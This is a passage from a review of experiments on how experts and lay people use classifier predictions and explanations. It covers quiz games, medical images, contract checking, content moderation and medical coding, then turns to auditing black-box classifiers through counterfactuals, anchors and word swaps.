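An earlier study, *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), compared quiz games played by 30 enthusiasts and 30 novices from a crowdsourcing site. The questions appeared word by word, starting with hard clues. Players could interrupt to answer, gaining ten points if they were right and losing five if they were wrong. A program searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest matches to the words shown so far. It could help players by showing a list of ten guesses with scores, passages from the matching texts, and highlights on the matching words in the question. The researchers switched each form of help on or off at random for each question.

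Without help, the novices interrupted much later than the experts. With help, they interrupted at about the same point, although they were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much, while the experts could ignore bad suggestions. The experts' accuracy improved most with highlights, and the novices' with matching passages. Only the experts benefited further from seeing both. The researchers suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can tell whether a passage is relevant.

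Eight of the twelve experts who played one question eventually identified the answer, an essay by Thoreau. The three who could see the matching passage all answered correctly before half the question had appeared, while nobody without it answered correctly until at least 72% had appeared. But experts can misread evidence. In another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a passage saying that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess, and the researchers think the word "not" may have confused them.

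The design can't show that knowledge caused the difference between the groups. The experts played against each other, while the novices played alone, and competition changes how early people are willing to answer. The experts also played about 66 questions each and the novices 20, so the experts had more practice with the computer. The baseline was no computer help, so the benefit wasn't necessarily due to the explanations.

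Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, found a way to separate knowledge from profession by turning the same people into experts on one subject and leaving them as lay people on another. Their study used images, not text. The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and there were three settings:

- **Sex of monarch butterflies.** The researchers taught the students how to tell males from females but did not teach the doctors, so the students were the experts.
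- **Monarch or viceroy butterflies.** They taught both groups, so everyone was an expert.
- **Chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung.** They taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts.

In each setting, participants saw four images, each supposedly from a different model with 97% accuracy. A heatmap highlighted either a relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. The researchers call this relevance the explanation's alignment with domain knowledge, which is close to what this reference calls plausibility. They also invented a faithfulness score, shown beside the heatmap, that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

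The table shows how much higher this score was for a relevant heatmap than for an irrelevant one, and for a high faithfulness score than for a low one.

| Setting and group | Relevant heatmap, when faithfulness is high / low | High faithfulness, when heatmap is relevant / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex: students (experts) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex: doctors (lay) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |
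| X-rays: doctors (experts) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| X-rays: students (lay) | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |

Experts cared mainly about whether the heatmap was relevant, whatever their profession. When both groups knew how to tell the butterfly species apart, they responded similarly. The doctors paid little attention to relevance when the images showed butterflies they knew nothing about. These results suggest that knowledge of the subject makes people judge an explanation by its plausibility.

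Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four effects in the lay groups was significant, the 0.80 for doctors who looked at butterflies, and none was significant for students who looked at X-rays. The doctors' result has a p-value of about 0.0008, which is significant if the usual 0.05 threshold is divided by the paper's 36 tests (about 0.0014), but not at the 0.0001 threshold the paper gives. When the heatmap was relevant, doctors looking at X-rays responded more to faithfulness than students did, but the difference fell just short of significance.

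Experts are right to reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relied on the wrong part of the lung. The 1.11 for doctors when faithfulness was low is worrying, though. A heatmap with a very low faithfulness score gives almost no information about the model, so its relevance shouldn't have affected the doctors' recommendation. A model auditor would probably have even less warning than the doctors, because most explanation tools don't put a faithfulness score beside each highlight.

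The study measured whether people would recommend a model, not whether they made better decisions with it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with text, suggests that knowledge may change what information people use without changing their decisions. Participants who knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge, while those who knew nothing about it found an explanation of the AI system's verdict more useful than no explanation. But familiarity with a claim made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the system. Most participants knew little or nothing about the claims, so the experiment doesn't establish how professional fact-checkers would behave.

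### Distrust of the system

Professionals often say they distrust AI tools. According to *Show Me the Work* (2025), fact-checkers say they are broadly sceptical of automation because they doubt it can handle the complexities of their work. In the news experiment, the journalists also trusted the system less than the crowdworkers did, both when it gave no explanations and when it showed highlights.

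Knowledge and distrust should affect the results differently. Someone who knows the subject will reject wrong labels more often but accept right ones, while someone who simply distrusts the system will reject both more often.

The tutors' results look more like distrust, or confidence in their own judgement. They resisted GPT-4's wrong labels better than the online workers did, but they also made less use of its right ones, and their accuracy without help didn't suggest that they knew more. Chen and colleagues suggest scepticism or confidence as the cause but measured neither, and the age difference between the groups could also have mattered.

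Knowledge seems a more likely explanation for the journalists' results. When the system was wrong, their tendency to follow it fell more than the crowdworkers' did. The fall was 1.26 standard deviations for journalists and 1.05 for crowdworkers compared with correctly rated items that were clearly true, and 1.22 and 0.65 compared with items that were mostly false. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from 27 people and only two wrongly rated items, both of which were easy to judge. Distrust could also have contributed, because the experiment did not vary how much people trusted the system.

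*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that experts tend to reject good advice and novices to accept bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The paper's own "experts", however, are people who consider themselves experts, whether or not they have training. Confidence and competence can have opposite effects on how well someone uses a classifier, so findings about one shouldn't be applied to the other.

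People who distrust a system may look for other information instead of just rejecting its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes what appears to be the same fact-checking experiment. Participants who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the underlying evidence, while those who relied more on it used its explanations. An inspector who opens the original report because she doubts the label may check it better than a trusting one. Distrust and knowledge would then be difficult to separate even in principle, because distrust leads people to acquire knowledge.

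### Applying lay results to professionals

If Schmitt and colleagues had recruited only crowdworkers, their results would have suggested that a news organization should expect the system to improve accuracy substantially, but the journalists' results gave no evidence of such a gain. A study with only online workers would likewise have overstated how much GPT-4's wrong labels mislead tutors, at least on the task Chen and colleagues used. Researchers who study lay people sometimes acknowledge that their findings may not apply to experts. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which tested ways of helping people check data that an AI had extracted from text, notes that professional data curators may prefer different supporting information and be less willing to accept explanations from a language model.

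Results from lay people can still help identify explanations that fail even in easy conditions. They may also apply to professionals working outside their speciality, such as a labour inspector judging a medical record. Professionals can also overrely on a model, as lay people do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians, who each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited its sources. Nobody told them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

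A study can compare experts with lay people only if both groups make the same judgments. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people read the same answers to patients' questions, but the physicians rated the answers' medical accuracy and potential for harm, while the lay people rated how understandable and trustworthy they were.

A text experiment could follow the butterfly study in making each group expert in one subject and lay in another. Labour inspectors and property lawyers could both check a classifier's labels on news reports about forced labour and on leases. If each group caught more wrong labels in its own subject while still accepting the right ones, that would suggest knowledge explains the difference. If the inspectors rejected more labels than the lawyers in both subjects, both right and wrong, distrust would be a more likely explanation. The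 experiment would also need documents that specialists often misjudge on their own, so that both groups have room to improve.

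## Experiments on contract checking and content moderation

Two experiments from 2024 tested explanations on work that professionals do. In one, people with legal training checked non-disclosure agreements, and the researchers mainly measured how accurate their answers were. In the other, social media moderators judged posts, and the researchers mainly measured how long they took.

### Checking contracts against the clock

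Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked participants whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. One statement was that the party receiving confidential information may copy some of it in some circumstances. The contracts averaged about 1,650 words. Participants had three minutes to answer a simple attention-check question about the contract, then seven minutes to judge the statement. Each person did this for up to six contracts.

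The predictions came from Flan-T5-3B, the model that the researchers had trained for the task. Participants saw a prediction only if they asked for it, and the button appeared after a delay of 30 to 70 seconds, to make them think for themselves first. There were five conditions:

1. Participants could see the prediction and the model's confidence in it.
2. They also had an "I don't know" option and a role to play, such as a paralegal assistant in a corporate law firm. They read about mistakes they had supposedly made before and what these had cost the client.
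3. They also received feedback after each answer, which described its consequences for the client.
4. After a first answer, they saw the contract with the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of its words highlighted, and answered again before receiving feedback. The scores came from a gradient method.
5. Instead of the highlighted contract, they saw the three training examples that had most influenced the prediction. These came with their labels and with their own most important words highlighted.

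Each condition had 35 to 40 participants, and the five conditions together produced 1,108 judgments.

| Condition | F1 points below the model alone | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% | – |
| 2. Role and "I don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| 3. Feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% | 1.7% |
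| 4. Feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| 5. Feedback and training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

People working with the model did worse than the model alone in every condition, by at least 9.6 points. They were right on at most 28% of the cases the model got wrong, and they gave wrong answers on many cases it got right. This was partly because they often didn't look at the prediction. In the first three conditions, they asked for it on only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six contracts.

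The largest improvement came from feedback, which does not explain the prediction. It raised the share of right answers on cases the classifier predicted correctly from 77.3% to 84.2%, a significant difference.

The fairest test of the explanations compares the last two conditions with the third, because all three included feedback. With explanations, people were right slightly more often when the model was right and much less often when it was wrong. This suggests overreliance, but the drop in accuracy when the model was wrong is based on very few cases. Each condition had about 220 judgments, and the model was wrong on roughly one in eight. The rates of 26.9% and 14.8% are consistent with 7 right answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so changing three answers would have removed most of the gap.

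The researchers also compared people's answers before and after they saw highlights:

| Model's prediction | First answer | Cases | Changed after the highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 46 | 11 became right |
| Right | Right | 323 | 15 became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 3 became wrong |

Among these cases, 11 answers improved and 18 got worse. That is too many cases for one condition, so the counts probably include the fifth condition's highlighted training examples. The breakdown omits cases where the person and the model were both wrong at first, and some of those answers may have improved. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that highlights do not consistently reduce overreliance or underreliance and may sometimes increase them.

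### Limits of the contract experiment

Small differences between the conditions may not be due to the explanations. The conditions seem to have run one after another, and the instructions for the later ones addressed people who had "taken part in similar studies before", so some participants may have done better in the later conditions because they had practised. The screens with explanations also appear to have shown the prediction to everyone, including people who had not asked for it. That alone could have made people agree with the model more often.

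All five conditions offered a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse with no AI help. It also provides little evidence about speed, because the researchers compared scores under a time limit rather than how long people took in each condition. They nevertheless conclude that predictions, with or without explanations, do not let people work faster without losing accuracy. The explanations were unlikely to save time because they appeared only after a first answer.

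Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues give a more general reason why the help failed. An expert has to put some effort into reading the contract before she can judge a prediction well, but once she has put in enough, she no longer needs the prediction. It would save her time only if she stopped reading as soon as she had an informed opinion and then used the prediction to settle it quickly. The researchers doubt that adding more information to the prediction will lead experts to work this way.

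The argument is weaker where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. If a contract contradicts a statement, one clause may prove the contradiction, and highlighting that clause could save a lawyer most of the reading. If the contract doesn't mention the subject, no clause can prove that, and the lawyer may have to read the whole document whatever the model highlights. The overall results don't show whether highlights helped more with contradictions.

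### Sending only some cases to experts

The researchers then considered deferral, in which the model decides most cases and sends the rest to a person. A second model, the deferral model, takes the contract, the statement and the first model's prediction as input and estimates whether that prediction is wrong. Explanations could help the deferral model find errors, or help the expert with the cases she receives.

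The best deferral model by the researchers' measure, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task, deferred 30% of the errors and 30% of the correct predictions, so it did no better than picking cases at random. GPT-4o, with 30 examples in its prompt, was somewhat selective, deferring 17.5% of the errors and about 11% of the correct predictions.

Adding highlights to the input lowered the share of errors caught from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o, and from 10% to 5% for a version of Llama 2. These percentages would fit a test set with 40 errors, in which case the drops would be one error and two errors. Differences this small don't show that highlights harm deferral, but there is no sign that they help. All three deferral models are old, and current ones might do better.

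To find out how experts would handle deferred cases, the researchers showed 43 participants only contracts that Flan-T5-3B had misjudged, and warned them that the model had probably made a mistake. Participants saw either highlights or influential training examples. On average, they said the explanations had affected their decisions slightly to moderately.

In about half of their 55 comments, participants said the explanation had pointed them to relevant passages. One wrote that it made a document "easier and quickier to go through". The model had often found the right clause but made the wrong prediction from it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore suggest telling experts that the evidence may be correct even when the prediction is wrong.

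Even so, participants answered only 25 of 73 cases (34.2%) correctly. The wrong reference labels described earlier partly explain this low score. After the researchers corrected 11 of the 29 labels they reviewed, the model's F1 score on those cases rose from zero to 27%, so some of the predictions counted as errors had been correct.

### Checking the projected gains from deferral

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used this result to project how well a team with perfect deferral would do. Flan-T5-3B was right on 88.7% of the 2,091 test questions. If the deferral model sent experts exactly the other 11.3%, and the experts got 34.2% of those right, the team's score would be

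$$0.887 \times 100\% + 0.113 \times 34.2\% = 92.6\%$$

The sum in the formula is a valid accuracy, even though it combines an accuracy (88.7%) with what the paper calls an F1 score (34.2%). This F1 score pools all the answers, and a pooled F1 score equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label.

The researchers say that the projected 92.6% is 13.9 points higher than the score of their best team in the first experiment, which implies that the team scored 78.7%. This comparison is less sound, because the team's cases were chosen to include similar numbers of all three labels, while the projection uses the test set's natural mix, in which contradictions are rarer. A better comparison is with the model alone, which scored 88.7% on the same test set, 3.9 points below the projection.

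Nearly all of the projected score comes from assuming perfect deferral. If people knew when the model's label was wrong, they could guess between the other two labels and be right half the time. That would bring the team to about 94%, which is higher than the experts scored.

The projection is very different with the deferral model the researchers actually had. It would send experts 30% of the errors and 30% of the correct predictions, or about 627 questions. If the experts got 34.2% of the errors right and 87% of the others, their best rate in the first experiment, the team's accuracy would be about 86%, lower than that of the model alone.

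The researchers also estimated how much time deferral would save. People took an average of 212 seconds to review a statement, so the 237 deferred questions would take 14 hours, compared with 123 hours for all 2,091. This estimate assumes that cases the model gets wrong take no longer to review than ordinary ones.

It also treats every question as if the lawyer had not yet read the contract. The test set pairs each of its 123 contracts with the same 17 statements, and the longer estimate allows an hour per contract. A lawyer who had read a contract once could probably check all 17 statements in much less than an hour. Deferral would leave her about two questions per contract, but she would still have to open and read many of the contracts to answer them. The real saving could therefore be far smaller than 109 hours.

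### Moderators judging posts

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, the messaging and social media platform. All of them had experience with abusive language, and none was a new hire. They decided whether posts broke the platform's rules, in three settings:

- **Post only.** The moderator saw the text of the post.
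- **Post and policy.** The moderator also saw a description of the rule that the post supposedly broke. The description was the same for every post that broke the rule.
- **Post and tags.** The moderator saw the post with passages marked by the part they played in breaking the rule, which makes this a structured explanation. In the paper's example, "immigrants are parasites", the first word is tagged as the target and protected characteristic, and the other two as a dehumanizing comparison.

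Each moderator judged 800 different posts in each setting, 2,400 in all. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the posts between them, so that an easy batch of posts couldn't favour one setting.

People had written the tags for an existing collection of posts. The best available model had an F1 score of only 53% at producing structured explanations, and the researchers thought its mistakes would hide any benefit from correct ones, so they simulated some errors instead of using the model's output. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and 10% followed the rules but had an explanation implying that they didn't. For instance, if a post quoted an insult in order to reject it, the researchers might delete the tag that marked the rejection. They edited the wrong explanations by hand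 to make the errors less obvious.

Calabrese and colleagues estimated the effect on time with a mixed-effects model that accounted for each post's length and each moderator's usual speed.

| | Policy text | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Margin given for the estimate | ±0.32 s | ±0.32 s |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
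| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post without tags, and tags reduced this by 7.4%. That saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which would otherwise take four hours. The margin in the table appears to be a standard error. If so, the true average saving is probably between 0.7 and 2.0 seconds per post. Policy text made practically no difference to the average time, perhaps because moderators already knew the rules.

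### Differences between moderators

Moderators differed widely in speed and in how tags affected them. Without explanations, the fastest took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. Tags made a significant difference to the speed of only 12 of the 25 moderators, three of whom became slower. The mixed-effects model treats the effect of tags on time as the same for everyone, so its margin of error may be too small for predicting how tags would affect moderators at another company.

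Some of the variation came from the order of the settings:

| When the moderator saw tags | Faster | No significant change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first setting | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| In the second or third setting | 7 | 9 | 0 |

All three moderators who were slower with tags had seen tags first. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said that the posts differed from those they usually judge, for example in slang and topics, and Calabrese and colleagues think that moderators needed time to get used to the posts. If so, whichever setting came first would look slow. This makes the results for individual moderators unreliable. It affects the average much less, and gave tags no obvious advantage, because tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other two settings came first for eight.

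The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation. Overall accuracy is a weak test, however, because 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have been 90% accurate. Without explanations, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%.

Moderators' error rate on posts with misleading explanations is a more useful measure, and it did not change significantly either, whether the post was harmless or broke the rules for a different reason. So there is no sign that tags led moderators to accept wrong flags, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The reference labels are also open to doubt because they came from crowdworkers, while the platform treats its moderators' decisions as correct.

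In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred tags, 8% preferred the policy text and 8% had no preference. They also said that they had used the two kinds of explanation differently:

| | Policy text | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Used consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Used only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored | 12% | 8% |

Some moderators criticized mistakes in the tags, even though 80% of the explanations were correct. They also said they sometimes had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time tags can save. When asked what makes posts difficult in their normal work, they mentioned slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Tags don't explain what a slang word means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that adding free-text explanations might improve accuracy on such posts, but not speed.

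### Why the two experiments differ

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Tags made moderators faster but not more accurate, and the contract experiment did not test whether explanations made people faster. Even if highlights had saved participants 7% of their time on a contract, this would not have appeared in the published comparison of scores.

The quality of the explanations also differed. People chose the moderators' tags, and most of the tags were correct. The contract highlights came from gradients, which can give high scores to words that a person would never mark. A fairer comparison would give lawyers passages chosen by other lawyers. If those didn't help either, the problem would be the task or the timing, not the gradient method.

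Tags also contain more information than highlights. A highlighted word in a contract shows a lawyer only that the word has a high score, and she has to work out why it matters. A tag also identifies the part of the rule involved. The policy text named the rule but didn't show where the post broke it. The same moderators used both the policy text and the tags, with the posts rotated between the two, so the difference between those results is the best evidence here that the form of an explanation matters. The comparison can't show whether the labels on the passages were necessary, because no setting used plain highlights.

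The timing of an explanation also matters. Moderators saw tags as soon as they opened a post, so the tags could guide their reading. Participants in the contract experiment read and answered before they saw an explanation, so it couldn't shorten their first reading.

The moderation experiment was much more likely to detect a small effect than the contract experiment. Calabrese and colleagues collected 20,000 judgments in each setting, and every moderator worked in all three. The contract experiment had about 220 judgments per condition and mostly compared different groups, so it could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one moderators got from tags. Also, its participants were paid volunteers judging contracts for an imaginary client, while the moderators were doing something close to their normal work.

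Neither experiment shows what would happen with explanations from a current model. If its tags contained more mistakes than the simulated ones, moderators might lose time checking them or stop using them. With fewer mistakes, the benefit could be larger than 7.4%.

### Time taken by medical coders

More recent experiments with working professionals come mainly from medical coding. In the trial reported in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 coders from Norway and Sweden each coded ten long and ten short discharge summaries. One group used a coding tool for the short summaries, and the other used it for the long ones. The tool suggested five to seven codes per summary but did not highlight evidence for them.

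| Summaries | Median time without the tool | Median time with the tool | Accuracy without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (average 307 words) | 270 s | 121.5 s | 62% / 67% |
| Short (average 166 words) | 101.5 s | 119 s | 60% / 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues report that code suggestions saved 123 seconds, or 46%, on long summaries but made no significant difference to the time spent on short ones. Accuracy improved on both, but not significantly. The time saved on long summaries suggests that code suggestions, even without explanations, can save far more time than the tags saved moderators.

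The 46% saving is probably too high, though. The summaries were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders who handled the long ones without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had the tool. The first group may have read Swedish more slowly. That group used the tool for the short summaries, which could explain why it seemed not to help there. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on both lengths, the four medians imply a saving of roughly 27%, with the rest due to differences between the groups. This is a rough estimate from 15 people, but it shows that the trial can't establish that the tool helps only with long texts.

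Another experiment did give coders evidence. *MKE-Coder (2025)* describes a system that suggests codes for Chinese medical records and shows the supporting passages. In a test on 100 records, novice coders were 8.65% more accurate with the system than on their own, and 6.66% more accurate than with suggestions from an earlier method. For coders with intermediate experience, the gains were 3.35% and 3.30%. Novices may have gained more because they had more room to improve. But the two systems suggested different codes, so the gains over the earlier method may come from better suggestions and not from the evidence.

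The largest of these trials has the same problem. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten certified coders at a hospital in Taiwan for 13 weeks and analysed 10,688 records. The coders worked either manually or with one of three models, which rotated weekly. One of the models, HAN, also highlighted the key terms for its codes.

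All three models were associated with significantly faster coding, and the researchers report that accuracy was maintained. HAN, the model with highlights, saved the least time, and coders were less likely to rate it favourably. HAN was also by far the weakest model, so these results don't show that the highlights were at fault. Its F1 score on the trial's records was 0.22, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2, which saved the most time, and at least 0.75 for BioMistral, which the coders liked best.

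It is surprising that such a weak model saved any time, and some of the apparent saving may reflect coders' growing experience with the system or a change in the records. Coders used AI for only 37% of records in October but 91% in December, so much of the manual work came from the start of the trial. Dai and colleagues could have isolated the effect of highlights by running the same model with and without them.

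Coders preferred BioMistral but worked fastest with PubMedGPT-2, which also shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to speed. People's own estimates of time saved may be no more reliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems (2026)* describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their clinical notes. Although 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, their impressions were not significantly associated with the measured change. The review also describes a separate group of 99 clinicians who saved about 46 seconds per patient but spent more time on records after hours. Timing each document, as the moderation experiment did, would miss that kind of extra work.

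## Using explanations to audit the classifier itself

A model auditor wants to know whether a classifier relies on something it should not, such as the name of a newspaper or the word "migrant". An auditor who works for a regulator or a customer may be unable to inspect the model because the company that built it keeps it confidential. The auditor can then only send it texts and study the labels and explanations it returns.

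### Auditing by query

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how much explanations can help in this situation. They describe an audit as a repeated exchange:

1. The auditor sends an input.
2. The company returns a label and an explanation, of a type that both sides agreed on beforehand.
3. The auditor either gives a verdict or sends another input.

The auditor must answer yes or no to whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the label. Two inputs that differ only in this feature form a pair, and the pair is responsive if the model labels them differently. A good auditor must always answer no if no pair is responsive, and must answer yes with high probability if the share of responsive pairs is above some threshold. If some pairs are responsive but their share is below the threshold, a limited number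 of queries can't guarantee either answer.

Suppose a simple classifier looks in a news report for withheld wages (weight 2), confiscated passports (1.5) and the word "migrant" (0.5). It adds up the weights of those it finds, subtracts 2, and labels the report "forced labour" if the score is above zero.

| Wages withheld | Passport taken | Score without "migrant" | Score with "migrant" |
|---|---|---|---|
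| No | No | −2 | −1.5 |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 2 |

The third pair is responsive because the classifier applies the label to a report of unpaid wages if the report calls the workers migrants, but not otherwise. It is the only responsive pair of the four, and the auditor could find it by trying them all.

Real classifiers respond to thousands of words, so an auditor can't try every combination. Without explanations, he could test random pairs until he found a responsive one. If 1% of pairs are responsive, he must test 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Yadav and colleagues ask whether explanations can reduce this number.

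### One counterfactual is enough for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the features $x$, the weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and bases the label on whether the result is positive. Yadav and colleagues show that a single counterfactual explanation is enough to answer the auditor's question about such a classifier. They define the counterfactual as the closest input, by straight-line distance, that gets a different label.

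To find it, look for the point $x'$ on the boundary between the two labels that minimises $\lVert x' - x \rVert^2$. Points on the boundary satisfy $w \cdot x' + b = 0$. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into minimising

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + 2\lambda\,(w \cdot x' + b)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x'$ to zero gives $x' = x - \lambda w$. Substituting this into the equation for the boundary gives $\lambda$, and so

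$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The counterfactual lies slightly further in the same direction, just across the boundary. The change from $x$ is therefore parallel to the weight vector, so exactly the features with nonzero weights change.

In the example, $w = (2, 1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -2$. A report with all three features is $x = (1, 1, 1)$, so its score is 2, and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 4 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 6.5$. The change is −2/6.5 times the weights, or about (−0.62, −0.46, −0.15). The last number is not zero, so the classifier gives weight to "migrant". The auditor also learns that this weight is a quarter of the weight on withheld wages, but he can't tell the size of either.

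The ratio may be more useful to an auditor than the verdict. Unless training forces small weights to exactly zero, a linear classifier will probably give some weight to nearly every common word, and the test would be positive for all of them. Yadav and colleagues prove that a feature with a small weight can have only a small share of responsive pairs, if the other weights and the inputs are suitably scaled. An auditor would do better to look for forbidden features with large weights than to object to every weight above zero.

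### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a rule that is supposedly enough for a prediction. For the report with all three features, the rule "wages withheld and passport taken" is enough, because the score is then at least 1.5 whatever else the report contains. This anchor leaves out "migrant", even though the classifier uses the word. For a report with unpaid wages and migrants but no passports, the anchor is "wages withheld and migrant", and the auditor can see the problem. So what an auditor learns from anchors depends heavily on which reports he sends.

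The auditing method in *XAudit* uses anchors to generate extra labelled examples. Every input that fits an anchor's rule has the same label, so the auditor can label such inputs without sending more queries and use them to estimate the weights. In the worst case, the extra examples add no information. If $b$ is zero, for instance, doubling every feature doubles the score and leaves the label unchanged, so an anchor that covers only such multiples of an input doesn't help to estimate the weights. The number of queries then grows in proportion to the number of features, as it does without explanations. Typical anchors were much more helpful. On a dataset about people's incomes, they let the researchers estimate the weights more accurately with less than half as many queries.

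Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of questions about its features. The explanation is the path of questions that led to the label. If the suspect feature is on the path, the auditor answers yes. Otherwise he changes one of the features that are on the path, to reach another branch, and tries again. In the worst case he must explore the entire tree, but on average he needed far fewer queries:

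| Data and suspect feature | Questions and end points in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These averages measure how quickly the auditor finds a feature that the tree uses, because every tree in the experiment used it. Confirming that a tree doesn't use the feature would take much longer. The method can also raise false alarms, because a tree may split on gender and then give the same label on both branches, so that gender is on the path but never changes the outcome.

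### What fails outside the theory

None of these datasets contains text, and the one-query result doesn't carry over to text even for the three-feature classifier. The counterfactual that exposed "migrant" has feature values of about 0.38, 0.54 and 0.85, but a report either mentions withheld wages or doesn't, so a counterfactual for text has to remove whole features. For the report with all three, the smallest change that works is deleting the withheld wages, which lowers the score to 0. This counterfactual doesn't change "migrant", so an auditor who followed the rule from the theory would wrongly clear the classifier.

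The opposite mistake is also possible. If the classifier subtracted 1 instead of 2, adding or removing "migrant" would never change the label of any real report, but the weight would still be 0.5 and the mathematical counterfactual would still show a change.

A neural network's embeddings vary continuously, but the nearest point across the classifier's decision boundary usually doesn't correspond to any word. Distance between embeddings also isn't a good guide to meaning. *NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one common set of embeddings, the distance is 3.9 between "pretty" and "ugly", 1.3 between "republicans" and "democrats", and 0.4 between "Monday" and "Tuesday". An auditor must also decide what counts as the feature. A report without the word "migrant" may still mention work visas or a worker's home country, and a classifier could use those as substitutes.

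Non-linear models cause a further problem, because the effect of a word depends on the rest of the text. A neural network might use "migrant" only in reports that don't mention passports. A counterfactual for a report that mentions them would then leave "migrant" unchanged, which would be correct for that report. The auditor would need explanations for many different reports and could never be sure of having tried the right ones.

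The theory also assumes that the company is honest. In the three-feature example, a company could hide its use of "migrant" by returning a counterfactual that changes the other two features by about −0.64 and −0.48 and leaves "migrant" unchanged. This point is on the boundary, so the auditor would see the label change just beyond it. It is only 2% further from the report than the true counterfactual. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points closer to the report than the company's counterfactual and looking for one with a different label, but in this example only about 1 in 3,600 such points would have a different label.

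Anchors are easier to check, but an auditor still needs up to 738 samples to estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, how often an anchor's rule holds. Random testing without explanations needs 59 pairs to find a feature that affects 5% of them. The researchers therefore recommend testing without explanations when the company is likely to lie. If the company answers every query from a different model, no query will reveal this, so they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor.

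### Highlights as evidence of bias

An auditor who suspects a particular word can test it directly by swapping it for another. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used such swaps to check whether highlights reveal bias in hate-speech classifiers. They took online comments that mention race, gender or religion and replaced the words for one group with words for another. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$, the unfairness of a single prediction is

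$$\left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

where $g$ is the original group and $G$ is the set of groups. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about a Muslim neighbour a 0.70 probability of being toxic, and the probability is 0.50 for a Christian neighbour and 0.60 for a Jewish one. The unfairness is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Averaging can hide bias, though. If the other two probabilities were 0.80 and 0.60, the result would be zero even though every swap changed the prediction.

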